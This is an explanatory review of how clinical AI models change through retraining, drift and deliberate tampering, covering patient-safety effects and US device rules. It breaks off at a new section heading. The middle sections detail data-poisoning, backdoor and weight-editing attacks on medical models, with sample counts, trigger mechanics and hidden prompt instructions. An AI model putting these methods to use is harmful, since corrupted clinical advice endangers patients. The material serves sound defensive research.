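# Intentional and unintentional changes to clinical AI models during training: effects on patient safety, version control and medical device rules

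## How training shapes a clinical model, and what counts as a change

A clinical AI model is software that takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray image or consultation notes, and produces an output relevant to their care, such as a risk score, a warning or a draft summary. Most current models are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote (Hill, *AI in imaging*, 2024). Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine the model's output for any input. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and inspecting them seldom reveals how the model will behave with a new patient. Anyone who changes the training data or process can therefore change the model's behaviour, on purpose or by mistake, without any visible change to the product.

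Such changes are routine. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo et al., 2025) reports that developers of tuberculosis-screening software regularly retrain their models on additional data and release the result under the same brand name. Controlling these changes involves engineering work (recording versions, comparing new with old, and undoing bad releases) and legal work, because many clinical models are medical devices and regulators have rules about when a device may change.

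### Making an image classifier

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air fills the space around the lung. Some forms lead to respiratory failure and cardiovascular collapse if untreated, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. A pneumothorax shows on a chest X-ray, but in a busy hospital the X-ray may wait in a long queue before a radiologist sees it. A triage model scores each new X-ray and moves the suspicious ones to the front.

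To build a clinical model, developers first need examples with known answers, called labels. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, had radiologists review 13,292 films, 3,107 of which showed a pneumothorax. Expert labels are expensive, and many large public datasets instead use labels of mixed quality that software extracts from written radiology reports, as Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues note in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025).

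Training then runs as a loop. The model scores a batch of films, a formula called the loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the training software adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After many thousands of rounds, the scores match the labels fairly well. This process reinforces the model's use of any feature that separates the labels, even if it is unrelated to the disease. For example, chest drains treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear on films with a positive label, and some models learned to flag the drain itself. The developers of the model that Rudolph and colleagues tested reduced this fault by adding hand-annotated films of patients lying on their backs. A developer can also fine-tune a finished model, which means using the same loop to train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as one hospital's own films.

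A model can score well on films it trained on and badly on new ones, so developers hold back a test set that plays no part in training. A common method, cross-validation, splits one dataset into parts and rotates which part serves as the test, so the test data still comes from the same source as the training data. Hill cites a systematic review in which studies that tested on independently collected data reported much lower accuracy than those that relied on cross-validation.

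After training, someone must still choose the decision threshold, which turns the model's score for each film into an alert or no alert. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity without changing the model's weights. Rudolph and colleagues found that, for collapsed lung in hospital inpatients, lowering the threshold from the manufacturer's 0.208 to 0.079 raised sensitivity from 76% to 96% and cut specificity from 90% to 71%. The sensitivities are rough because they rest on about 25 collapsed lungs. Over a year's 15,786 routine films, the share that set off an alert rose from 10.6% to 30.5%.

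The following invented example will recur. A triage model reads 10,000 chest films a month, of which 200 show a collapsed lung. After the manufacturer retrains the model, its sensitivity falls from 92% to 88%, while its specificity stays at 90%.

| Per month | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs flagged | 184 | 176 |
| Collapsed lungs missed | 16 | 24 |
| False alarms | 980 | 980 |
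| All alerts | 1,164 | 1,156 |
| Films classified correctly | 90.04% | 89.96% |

The 2% rate is close to the 2.5% that Rudolph and colleagues estimated for outpatients at a Munich university hospital. Missed cases rise by half, but overall accuracy changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point because it depends mostly on the 9,800 films without a collapsed lung. The number of alerts hardly changes either, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy and alerts would probably not notice the increase in missed cases.

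The manufacturer normally freezes the weights before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, calls such a model locked, meaning that the same input gives the same output and use does not alter the model. Models that keep learning from patient data during use are technically possible, but the FDA had not authorised any by November 2024, according to its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). A locked model changes only from one version to the next. A version here means a fixed combination of weights, code, settings and decision threshold, so a change to any of these makes a new version.

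### Making a medical language model

Two companies usually build a language model that summarises consultations or answers clinical questions. The first trains a foundation model, a large general model on which many products are built, to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. These documents typically have no disease labels, and according to the FDA, the datasets are often too large for developers to know everything in them. The second company adapts the model to a medical task. It may fine-tune the weights on clinical examples, and it usually writes a prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies each request. Rewording the prompt can change the answers even when the weights stay the same, so the prompt is also part of a language model's version.

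Testing is harder here than for the X-ray classifier. The same input can produce differently worded outputs, there may be no single score to set a threshold on, and somebody has to decide what counts as an error. The FDA gives the example of a product that is meant to summarise a patient's visit but adds a diagnosis nobody raised during it. If the summary is fluent, it could still pass a check on style and completeness.

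Under this division of labour, the device company can update or retrain its own product, but the supplier can also update the foundation model underneath it, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sets out. The supplier's update may change the product's behaviour even though the device company has done nothing.

Device law determines who is responsible for the trained model. In the United States, software is a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat, mitigate, cure or prevent disease, with some statutory exclusions, such as software for hospital administration. A general-purpose foundation model usually has no such intended use, but a diagnostic product built on it does, and the product's manufacturer is legally responsible for it. A company that builds on purchased software gives up control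 over how that software develops but, according to an older guidance that the FDA quotes, "still bears the responsibility" for the device's safe performance. The agency's discussion paper of August 2026 takes the same position. The manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), and the agency asks how manufacturers might detect a supplier's updates. The discussion paper has no legal force; the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. Provider groups have been lobbying the agency to place responsibility for generative devices on the technology companies, as Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026).

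### Four kinds of change

A planned change can improve a model overall and still make it worse on some cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial mammography model on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The model rates each examination from 1 to 10. Of 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave the top score to 87.1% and the newer one to 93.5%, while the share of all examinations with that score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Such an improvement can matter a great deal to an individual patient. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* describes a lung nodule, later found to be cancerous, that one version missed and a newer version detected. But in the Norwegian study, while 58 cancers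 gained the top score, 11 lost it. In a programme that acted only on a score of 10, those 11 would be new errors, meaning cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

A planned change can also have unintended effects. Codlin and colleagues compared two versions of a tuberculosis-screening model on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive laboratory test. The newer version had a slightly better area under the curve (the chance that a diseased patient scores higher than a healthy one), at 0.78 against 0.76, but its scores were also generally higher. A clinic that kept its old threshold of 0.217 would have seen sensitivity rise from 90.4% to 96.4% and specificity drop from 45.8% to 23.1%, with 36.4% more people sent for laboratory tests. Raising the threshold to 0.480 restored the old sensitivity and brought specificity to 43.2%, which was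 not statistically different from before. The problem was therefore using the old threshold with the new weights, since retraining had done little harm to the model's ability to tell sick people from healthy ones. If the scores had shifted down instead, keeping the old threshold would have caused the clinic to miss more cases.

An unplanned fault breaks something that nobody meant to change. A script may attach labels to the wrong films, or a step that prepares the images may start to crop them differently. A model can also learn to use an irrelevant feature during training, as with the chest drains. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists published examples, including a hip-fracture model that relied mainly on patient traits and hospital process data, almost regardless of the X-ray, and a melanoma model influenced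 by surgeons' ink marks on the skin. Unplanned faults and the unintended effects of planned retraining are both accidental changes.

Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to the training data, the training process or the weights.

Drift differs from a change to the model because the model stays the same while the conditions around it change. *The impact of updated imaging software* reports an example. After a software update to an ultrasound technique, two unchanged breast-cancer models performed better on the new images (the area under the curve for one rose from 0.872 to 0.934), and a third performed worse, falling from 0.894 to 0.847. To ward staff, drift can look just like a change to the model, and only a record of which version was running can rule out either one.

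The same ambiguity affects the causes of a changed model. The eight additional missed collapsed lungs in the invented example could have several causes. The manufacturer may have added films from a new hospital, which lowered all scores a little, and not reset the threshold. The software that extracts labels may have read "no change in the known pneumothorax" as "no pneumothorax", so that several hundred positive films were used in training as negatives. Or someone with access to the database may have relabelled those same films on purpose. The faulty software and the deliberate relabelling could produce identical training data, and then identical weights, in which case no test of the finished model could tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, above all records of who changed what and when. The distinction matters because the remedy depends on the cause. The manufacturer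 would need to reset the threshold in the first case, repair the script and retrain in the second, and treat everything the intruder could reach as suspect in the third.

### From a wrong output to a harmed patient

A triage model's error reaches a patient through a clinician, who may catch it or go along with it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between following wrong advice despite evidence against it and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The second is a risk when a model fails to flag a collapsed lung. The X-ray stays in the ordinary queue, so treatment comes late even if the radiologist spots the problem, and the missing alert may make the radiologist less likely to spot it.

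There is experimental evidence for that last effect. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest films four times, once unaided and three times with results from a sham AI. Four of the films showed lung cancer, but the sham AI called them normal. Unaided, the five radiologists in the analysis failed to order a follow-up scan for these films in 2.7% of readings. When they saw the wrong result and were told it would be kept in the patient's file, they failed to order one in 33.0%. The figure was 20.7% when the display also drew a box around the suspicious region on films the AI called abnormal, possibly because the boxes left the radiologists more attention for the other films.

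Lung cancer is a different finding from a collapsed lung, and four films are very few, so these rates do not carry over to the invented hospital, but they do give a sense of scale. If radiologists overlooked between 20.7% and 33.0% of the films that the model wrongly left unflagged, about three to five collapsed lungs a month would go undetected before the retraining and five to eight after it. The other patients whose collapsed lungs the model missed would be diagnosed, but later than they should be.

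Other studies find the same tendency, but its strength varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, some of them wrong. Wrong suggestions cut correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a far smaller loss, 9.6% for students and 4.3% for qualified radiographers. The larger effects come from simulated systems, and in the mammogram study the suggestion was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, so effects of that size may not occur in ordinary practice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that even when trainees put a breast image in the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they changed the patient's management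 to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases.

False alarms also do harm, though usually less per patient. Each of the 980 takes a radiologist's time and delays the reading of another film, and some lead to scans or procedures the patient did not need.

Little is known about how often these problems injure patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 adverse events for 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, with problems of use, software and output reported most often. Neither count separates out harm caused by changes to a model, and neither would include a missed diagnosis that nobody traced to the software. Studies that follow patients could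 fill the gap, but Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of the 1,357 AI devices with US clearance or approval by December 2025 had been evaluated for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

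## Deliberate tampering with data, weights and supplied models

Many people and organisations can influence what a clinical model learns, and any of them could misuse that influence. The intruder in the invented example worked through a hospital database, but tampering could also come from web authors, data contractors, partner hospitals or model suppliers.

How easily testing can detect tampering depends on what the tampering does to the model. General degradation makes the model worse at everything, so almost any test will reveal it. A targeted falsehood makes the model wrong about one subject, such as the safety of a drug, for everyone who asks, and testers will find it only by asking about that subject. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger, such as an odd phrase in a note or a small mark on an image. Even a very large test set will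 not reveal a backdoor unless some of its inputs contain the trigger.

### Web text used for pre-training

Foundation models learn from text that developers gather from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page has some access to the training data, without needing a password or any knowledge of the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical pre-training collection.

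In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a share hundreds of times smaller. They replaced a little of The Pile, a popular public collection of training text that includes medical literature, with medical misinformation written by an AI system. In one run they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) with false claims about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the open-source benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical language models.

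The result is a targeted falsehood that needs no trigger, but its effect is fairly weak. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a model that used to give harmful answers to 20 questions in 100 would now give them to about 21. Tangermann's headline, which describes the "whole thing" becoming compromised, greatly overstates this. But a small increase could still matter in a model that answers millions of questions. The benchmarks probably did not detect it because a general medical examination has few questions about vaccines, and a change of one answer in a hundred would be hard to notice.

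The experiment placed the false articles directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filters the developer uses. According to NYU Langone, the team's own institution, the researchers showed that false articles can be hidden in a web page's code, where human readers won't see them but software that collects training text can still pick them up. One of their examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. The same summary describes the team injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the paper describes a simulated attack on The Pile, and outsiders had no access to the training of either commercial model. The web also contains a great deal of medical misinformation that nobody planted to corrupt training data, and TechSpot points out that existing models have already absorbed some of it.

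### Hospital records, images and labels

Medical records and images are a smaller target than the web, and usually only insiders can reach them. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists the people who handle this data in their ordinary work: radiology technicians, pathology staff, those who document care in the electronic record, data analysts and research coordinators. None of them needs access to the model's code or training computers to tamper with the data.

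The effect of tampering with training data depends on what the person changes. Wrong labels scattered at random add noise and make the model somewhat worse in general. Wrong labels on one group of patients, or on films from one scanner, cause a targeted fault, in which the model learns to miss disease in those cases. To create a backdoor, the person would have to add the same small feature to many images and give all of those images the same wrong label, so that the model learns to rely on the feature. Some models came to flag chest drains through the same mechanism, but nobody chose that feature deliberately.

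Medical image datasets are small enough for one person's changes to matter greatly. Relabelling 250 of the positive films in Taylor and colleagues' collapsed-lung dataset as normal would alter less than 2% of the dataset but 8% of its examples of disease. Nobody has measured how this would affect the sensitivity of a model trained on this dataset, and the effect would depend on which films were relabelled.

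In 2024, researchers showed that backdoors can work in medical imaging by planting one in an imaging foundation model with 8 altered images in a training set of 288. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time, while accuracy on clean images held up, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The researchers froze the model's weights and trained only a small added component, equivalent to 0.1% of its parameters. The attack therefore needed little computing power, but the attackers controlled a step of the training. A technician who can only add images to an archive would not have that control and would probably need more altered images.

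Language models can respond to false labels differently from image classifiers. In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on Chinese medical examination questions. They gave 125 questions about fever wrong answers and mixed them with 2,000 correctly answered questions on other subjects. Accuracy on fever questions in the test set stayed at 79.8%. It also did not fall in other runs, in which they replaced the diseases, symptoms or organs in the questions. Their explanation is that a wrong answer alone affects only the link between one question and one answer, while the model has learned a great deal about fever from other text. An image classifier that learns to recognise a disease entirely from labels has no such additional knowledge.

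### Clinician feedback

Many language models also learn from ratings. People compare or score the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second would score highly. In a clinical product, the raters may be the doctors and nurses who use it, so anyone with a user account could submit dishonest ratings.

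Abtahi and colleagues imagine an insider who uses feedback to bias a decision-support model towards certain medications, and another who feeds false ratings to an operating-room scheduling system until it favours particular surgeons. The first would produce a targeted fault that looks like ordinary variation in clinical opinion. Neither scenario comes from an experiment on a clinical product. Outside medicine, Souly and colleagues cite 2023 work by Rando and Tramèr showing that poisoned feedback can plant a backdoor.

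The manufacturer of a locked device has time before releasing the next version to check who submitted the ratings and whether most of the change came from a few accounts. If the model learned continuously from its users, there would be no time between updates for these checks.

### Fine-tuning sets

A fine-tuning set is much smaller than a pre-training collection, so each example has more influence on the model. People with access to the set include the employees and contractors who write or collect the examples and, if the manufacturer downloads a public dataset, its publisher. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate a contractor, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web text.

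After wrong answers alone failed, Xie and colleagues added explanations. One poisoned example was a question about which pattern of fever is typical of typhoid. The right answer is continued fever, but the answer given was remittent fever, in which the temperature swings widely, with a plausible sentence about bacterial toxins upsetting the body's temperature control. With 125 such examples and 1,300 correct ones on other subjects, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 71.6% on fever questions and from 82.1% to 78.9% on all others.

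This degradation is targeted, but the measurement is noisy. The test set had 183 fever questions, so the drop amounts to 15 questions. The original model's score on those questions differed by 2.2 percentage points when the researchers ran it on a different pair of graphics cards. A repeat targeting inflammation gives firmer evidence because it had 577 test questions. In that test, 250 poisoned examples lowered accuracy on inflammation from 87.0% to 80.6%, while accuracy on other subjects fell by 3.5 percentage points. The attack had no effect on a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, apparently because that model had too little medical knowledge to degrade.

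The fever attack lowered the model's overall benchmark score from 82.0% to 78.5%, but a drop of that size would have given nobody reason to suspect tampering. The score fell to 78.4% when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on correct examples alone, with somewhat longer explanations, because fine-tuning can make a small model forget things even when every example is right. Only a separate score for fever would have revealed the problem. When 400 of the 1,300 correct examples were about fever, accuracy on fever recovered to 75.4%. A manufacturer that includes good data on every subject it cares about therefore has some protection against this attack.

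Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) had already shown, in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, that poisoned fine-tuning could insert chosen words into clinical answers. They tested BioGPT, a biomedical model built on the very old GPT-2 design, and a version they had fine-tuned on 65,000 breast cancer notes. In their leading example, the poisoned model recommends mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, where a clean model recommends Tylenol for pain. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on fluency and similarity to a reference answer, but those measures do not check whether the drug is correct, so they were unlikely to catch the substitution.

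### One hospital in a federated project

In a federated project, several hospitals train a shared model without sharing their patients' data. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting weights to a coordinator. The coordinator combines them, typically by averaging, and returns the new model for another round. The coordinator never sees the records, which protects patients' privacy but prevents it from checking the labels.

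Anyone who controls the data or the training computer at one hospital can influence the model that all the others use. If they poison only the data, updates from the other hospitals will dilute the effect. They could also alter the weights just before sending them, so the update need not resemble one produced by real training. Depending on what they change, the result could be general degradation, a targeted fault or a backdoor.

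Abtahi and colleagues describe a pathology model that learns from one compromised hospital to misclassify a rare cancer, and they guess that the partners would need more than a year to notice. They base this scenario on studies of federated learning in other fields and did not run the attack. Still, a rare cancer is a sensible choice because each partner would see few cases, so errors would accumulate slowly and the other hospitals would have few correct examples to counteract the false ones. Xie and colleagues' results with correct fever examples suggest that this shortage of correct examples could matter a good deal.

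### Stored weights

A trained model is a file, and anyone who can overwrite the file can change the model without touching any training data. That includes staff with write access to the manufacturer's storage and intruders who steal their passwords. For an open model, it also includes anyone who downloads a copy, edits it and passes it on.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, showed how selective an edit to a model's weights can be. Language models store many factual associations, such as the link between insulin and high blood sugar, in particular layers. Han and colleagues calculated a change to 1.1% of the weights, all in a single layer, that replaced a true association with a false one. They tested 1,025 false biomedical statements on open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters.

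On average, the edits lowered the probability of the correct completion and sharply raised that of the false one, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. In several contexts, an edited GPT-J model described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. Editing succeeded more often than fine-tuning on the same falsehoods and disturbed unrelated answers less. The statements came from GPT-4o, and a physician who inspected 50 of the test entries judged 47 to be fully consistent with the intended falsehood, so the test set contains a little noise.

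Han and colleagues checked for general damage from the edits by measuring perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text, and found no change. This is a weak test of safety because one false statement about one drug affects almost none of the predictions in a large body of text. A medical examination would probably miss the false statement for the same reason. Larger changes are easier to detect. When the researchers edited Llama-3 8B with false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing examination, its answers differed from the original model's in 36.0% of cases.

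Das and colleagues also tried weight editing on BioGPT. It produced less coherent answers than poisoned fine-tuning did, so weight editing does not always leave a model sounding normal. Any edit also changes the file's hash, so a manufacturer that recorded the hash of the approved file can detect the change even if no test of the model's answers reveals it.

### A model obtained from a supplier

A manufacturer that builds on another company's model inherits any earlier changes to it. Tampering could come from the supplier's employees, from anyone who breaks into its systems or, if the model is on a public repository, from whoever uploaded it. Das and colleagues describe PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers edited GPT-J to give false information on a chosen subject. They then published it on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, to show that users might download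 it without knowing it had been altered.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest medical experiment of this kind, reported in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They imagined an attacker who fine-tunes a model maliciously and distributes it for others to build into their products. Their training set had 1,000 summarised notes from intensive care patients. For each note, they prepared a normal and a harmful answer on three tasks: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe, and which diagnostic tests to order. The harmful answers discouraged vaccination, prescribed ibuprofen together with warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), and ordered unnecessary scans. They then fine-tuned models on either the normal or the harmful answers and compared them on about 200 new patients.

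| Model | Recommends the vaccine: clean / poisoned | Prescribes the dangerous pair: clean / poisoned | Orders an MRI scan: clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% / 20.4% | 0.5% / 60.2% | 45.5% / 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 77.1% | 21.9% / 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% / 12.9% | 5.5% / 94.5% | 46.8% / 98.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% / 1.5% | 1.5% / 91.0% | 23.9% / 90.6% |

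These models are now old, but the results give no sign that size protected them. Llama-3.3 was about as easy to corrupt as the smallest Llama-2, which has a tenth as many parameters. The poisoned models gave some answers that would have been dangerous, such as recommending ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers, and they supported these answers with plausible reasons.

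Yang and colleagues conclude that the poisoning barely changed scores on medical benchmarks, which is mostly true for GPT-4o. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, the model with poisoned drug advice scored 80.2% and the clean model 80.8%. But on a second examination set, MedMCQA, the model with poisoned vaccine advice scored 69.9% against 73.6% for the clean model, a gap several times larger than the standard errors. A manufacturer with a clean version for comparison might have noticed that drop, but could not have inferred from it that the model now advised most patients against vaccination.

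The fault appeared with ordinary patient notes and needed no secret trigger, so a tester who asked about vaccination for ten patients would have found it at once. The attack also assumed complete control of the fine-tuning data. It is therefore much better evidence of what a dishonest supplier could do than of what a contractor could do by slipping a few bad examples into a large dataset.

A supplier can produce similar behaviour without changing the weights. When Yang and colleagues added a line of hidden instructions to the prompt, the rate at which GPT-4o recommended vaccines fell from 88.1% to 6.5%. A check that covers only the weights would miss this change because it is made in the prompt, not during training.

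The effects of tampering with a foundation model may also fade before the model reaches patients, because the supplier and the device company both train it further. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at rates that varied with how they had planted it. They describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive the later stages of training as inconclusive. Han and colleagues argue that an edit to a base model can carry over to chatbots built from it. This is plausible, but how much of the edit survives will depend on the amount and subject matter of the further training.

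### Number or share of poisoned examples

Abtahi and colleagues state that the effect of poisoning depends only on the absolute number of poisoned samples, not on their share of the data. They put this number at 100 to 500 samples, regardless of the size of the dataset. If so, a larger dataset would not be safer, because an attacker would not need to add more examples as it grew.

The best evidence for this view comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, as is normal, up to 260 billion tokens. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The 250 documents made up 0.0035%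 of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the share fell by a factor of more than 20 with little change in the outcome.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still behaved normally without the trigger, and its scores on standard language benchmarks were close to those of a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

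Xie and colleagues tested the same claim for their false explanations about fever and got a different answer.

| Poisoned examples | Correct examples | Poisoned share | Accuracy on fever questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | None | – | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| 0 | 1,300 | 0% | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| 63 | 650 | 8.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| 125 | 1,300 | 8.8% | 71.6% | 78.9% |
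| 125 | 2,600 | 4.6% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| 250 | 2,600 | 8.8% | 72.7% | 76.7% |

With 125 poisoned examples, doubling the number of correct examples almost removed the effect, and doubling the poisoned examples as well restored it. Using 63 poisoned examples had little effect, even at the same 8.8% share. The attack seems to have needed both a minimum number and a minimum share of poisoned examples.

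The difference probably lies in what the model has to learn. A backdoor trigger is usually a phrase that appears nowhere else in the training data, so clean examples don't contradict it, and adding more of them changes little. A falsehood about fever conflicts with what the model has already learned and with every correct example that touches on the subject. Xie and colleagues give this explanation, and it fits their finding that correct fever examples reduced the damage. But the evidence for it is thin, because the comparison between 1,300 and 2,600 correct examples depends on 13 test questions, and the larger sets also included longer explanations, which could have had an effect of their own.

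Other medical experiments do not settle whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share. Yang and colleagues found that harmful recommendations increased with the poisoned share, but they varied the share within a set of 1,000 notes, so the number rose too. Alber and colleagues reported their vaccine result as a share, which leaves open whether 2,000 articles would have the same effect in a collection ten times larger. For now, the claim that only the number matters has good support for backdoors with a rare trigger in language models, but it should not be applied to targeted falsehoods. These are arguably the more worrying threat in a medical product because they affect every patient to whom the subject is relevant.

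Souly and colleagues did not test images, so their figure of 250 may not apply to radiology. The imaging experiment with 8 poisoned images in 288 shows that far fewer can be enough when the attacker controls part of the training. In many hospital datasets, the distinction between the number and the share of poisoned samples has little practical importance. An insider who relabels 250 of Taylor and colleagues' films matches the number in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and the share is more than 10,000 times larger than the one that sufficed for their biggest model. The distinction matters more for the enormous datasets behind foundation models, where a manufacturer cannot rely on the volume of clean data for protection.

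Extrapolation to larger language models is also uncertain, because the biggest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters and current foundation models are much larger. The flat trend from 600 million parameters upwards gives some reason to expect that the number of poisoned documents needed will stay low. But the behaviours they planted were simple, and they say that more complex ones may need more data. Models that reason step by step before answering may be harder to poison. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) reports that these models often detect a planted inconsistency partway through and return to a sound argument. The same paper shows that attackers can also corrupt the written reasoning in training examples. Xie and colleagues switched off their model's step-by-step reasoning, so their results do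 not show whether it would have corrected the answers about fever.

### Projected attacks and real ones

Abtahi and colleagues' paper combines measured results with guesses. Its main figures, 100 to 500 samples and a success rate of 60% or more, come from the 41 security studies it reviewed. The experiments used different models, tasks and definitions of success, and many were outside medicine, so the figures are not the odds that an attack on a particular hospital would work. The lower end of the sample range is also hard to reconcile with Souly and colleagues' result, in which 100 documents were too few.

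The paper's eight attack scenarios are hypothetical, and a note to its table calls them "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". Five are rated medium confidence and three low. In one of the low-confidence scenarios, labelled "Novel; no precedent", a group spends between $50,000 and $200,000 to send fake patients to real appointments. An AI scribe writes their scripted histories into the hospital record, and these then enter the training data of later models. In another, an insider alters historical data on organ transplants so that a model favours certain centres.

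The detection times are also estimates, based on the authors' judgement. The paper's summary gives 6 to 12 months for suspicious patterns to surface through routine monitoring, and the paper suggests three to five years for the transplant scenario. No one has timed the discovery of a real attack. A delay of months is believable for a fault that affects few patients and resembles ordinary error, like the one in the invented triage model. But a risk assessment should not treat the figure as an observed one, and a hospital that checked its model against confirmed diagnoses every month might find the fault much sooner.

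None of these studies documents the poisoning of a clinical model in actual use. This is only slightly reassuring, because an attack mistaken for drift or a labelling fault would not have been recorded as an attack.

The closest real event is a hoax from early 2024. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (Smithsonian magazine, *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*). They made the papers absurd on purpose. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper states outright that it is made up. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing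 it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit it.

The experiment involved general chatbots, not medical devices, and no one has reported that it injured a patient. It also did not establish how the false information reached the answers. The preprints may have entered the training data, as the team intended, or the chatbots may have found them through a live web search, in which case the weights never changed. A few months is a short time to train a model on new text and release it, so search seems the more likely route for at least some of the answers. The remedy depends on the route, because a search tool can drop a bad page immediately, while a falsehood in the weights remains until the developer changes the model.

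The false papers also deceived three researchers at an institute in India, who cited them as genuine in an article that the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published and later retracted, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Before the retraction, a developer who excluded blogs and preprints from the training data but trusted peer-reviewed journals could still have included a reference to the disease.

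## Accidental changes when a clinical model is retrained

Retraining can damage a model even when everyone involved is honest and careful. The new data may contain wrong labels, or the new model may lose something the old one had learned. Some of these faults raise test scores, and several look like sabotage.

Most studies of the problem measure performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a diseased patient scores higher than a healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not change when all the scores shift together, even if an old threshold stops working, as happened in Codlin and colleagues' tuberculosis study.

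### How often manufacturers report retraining

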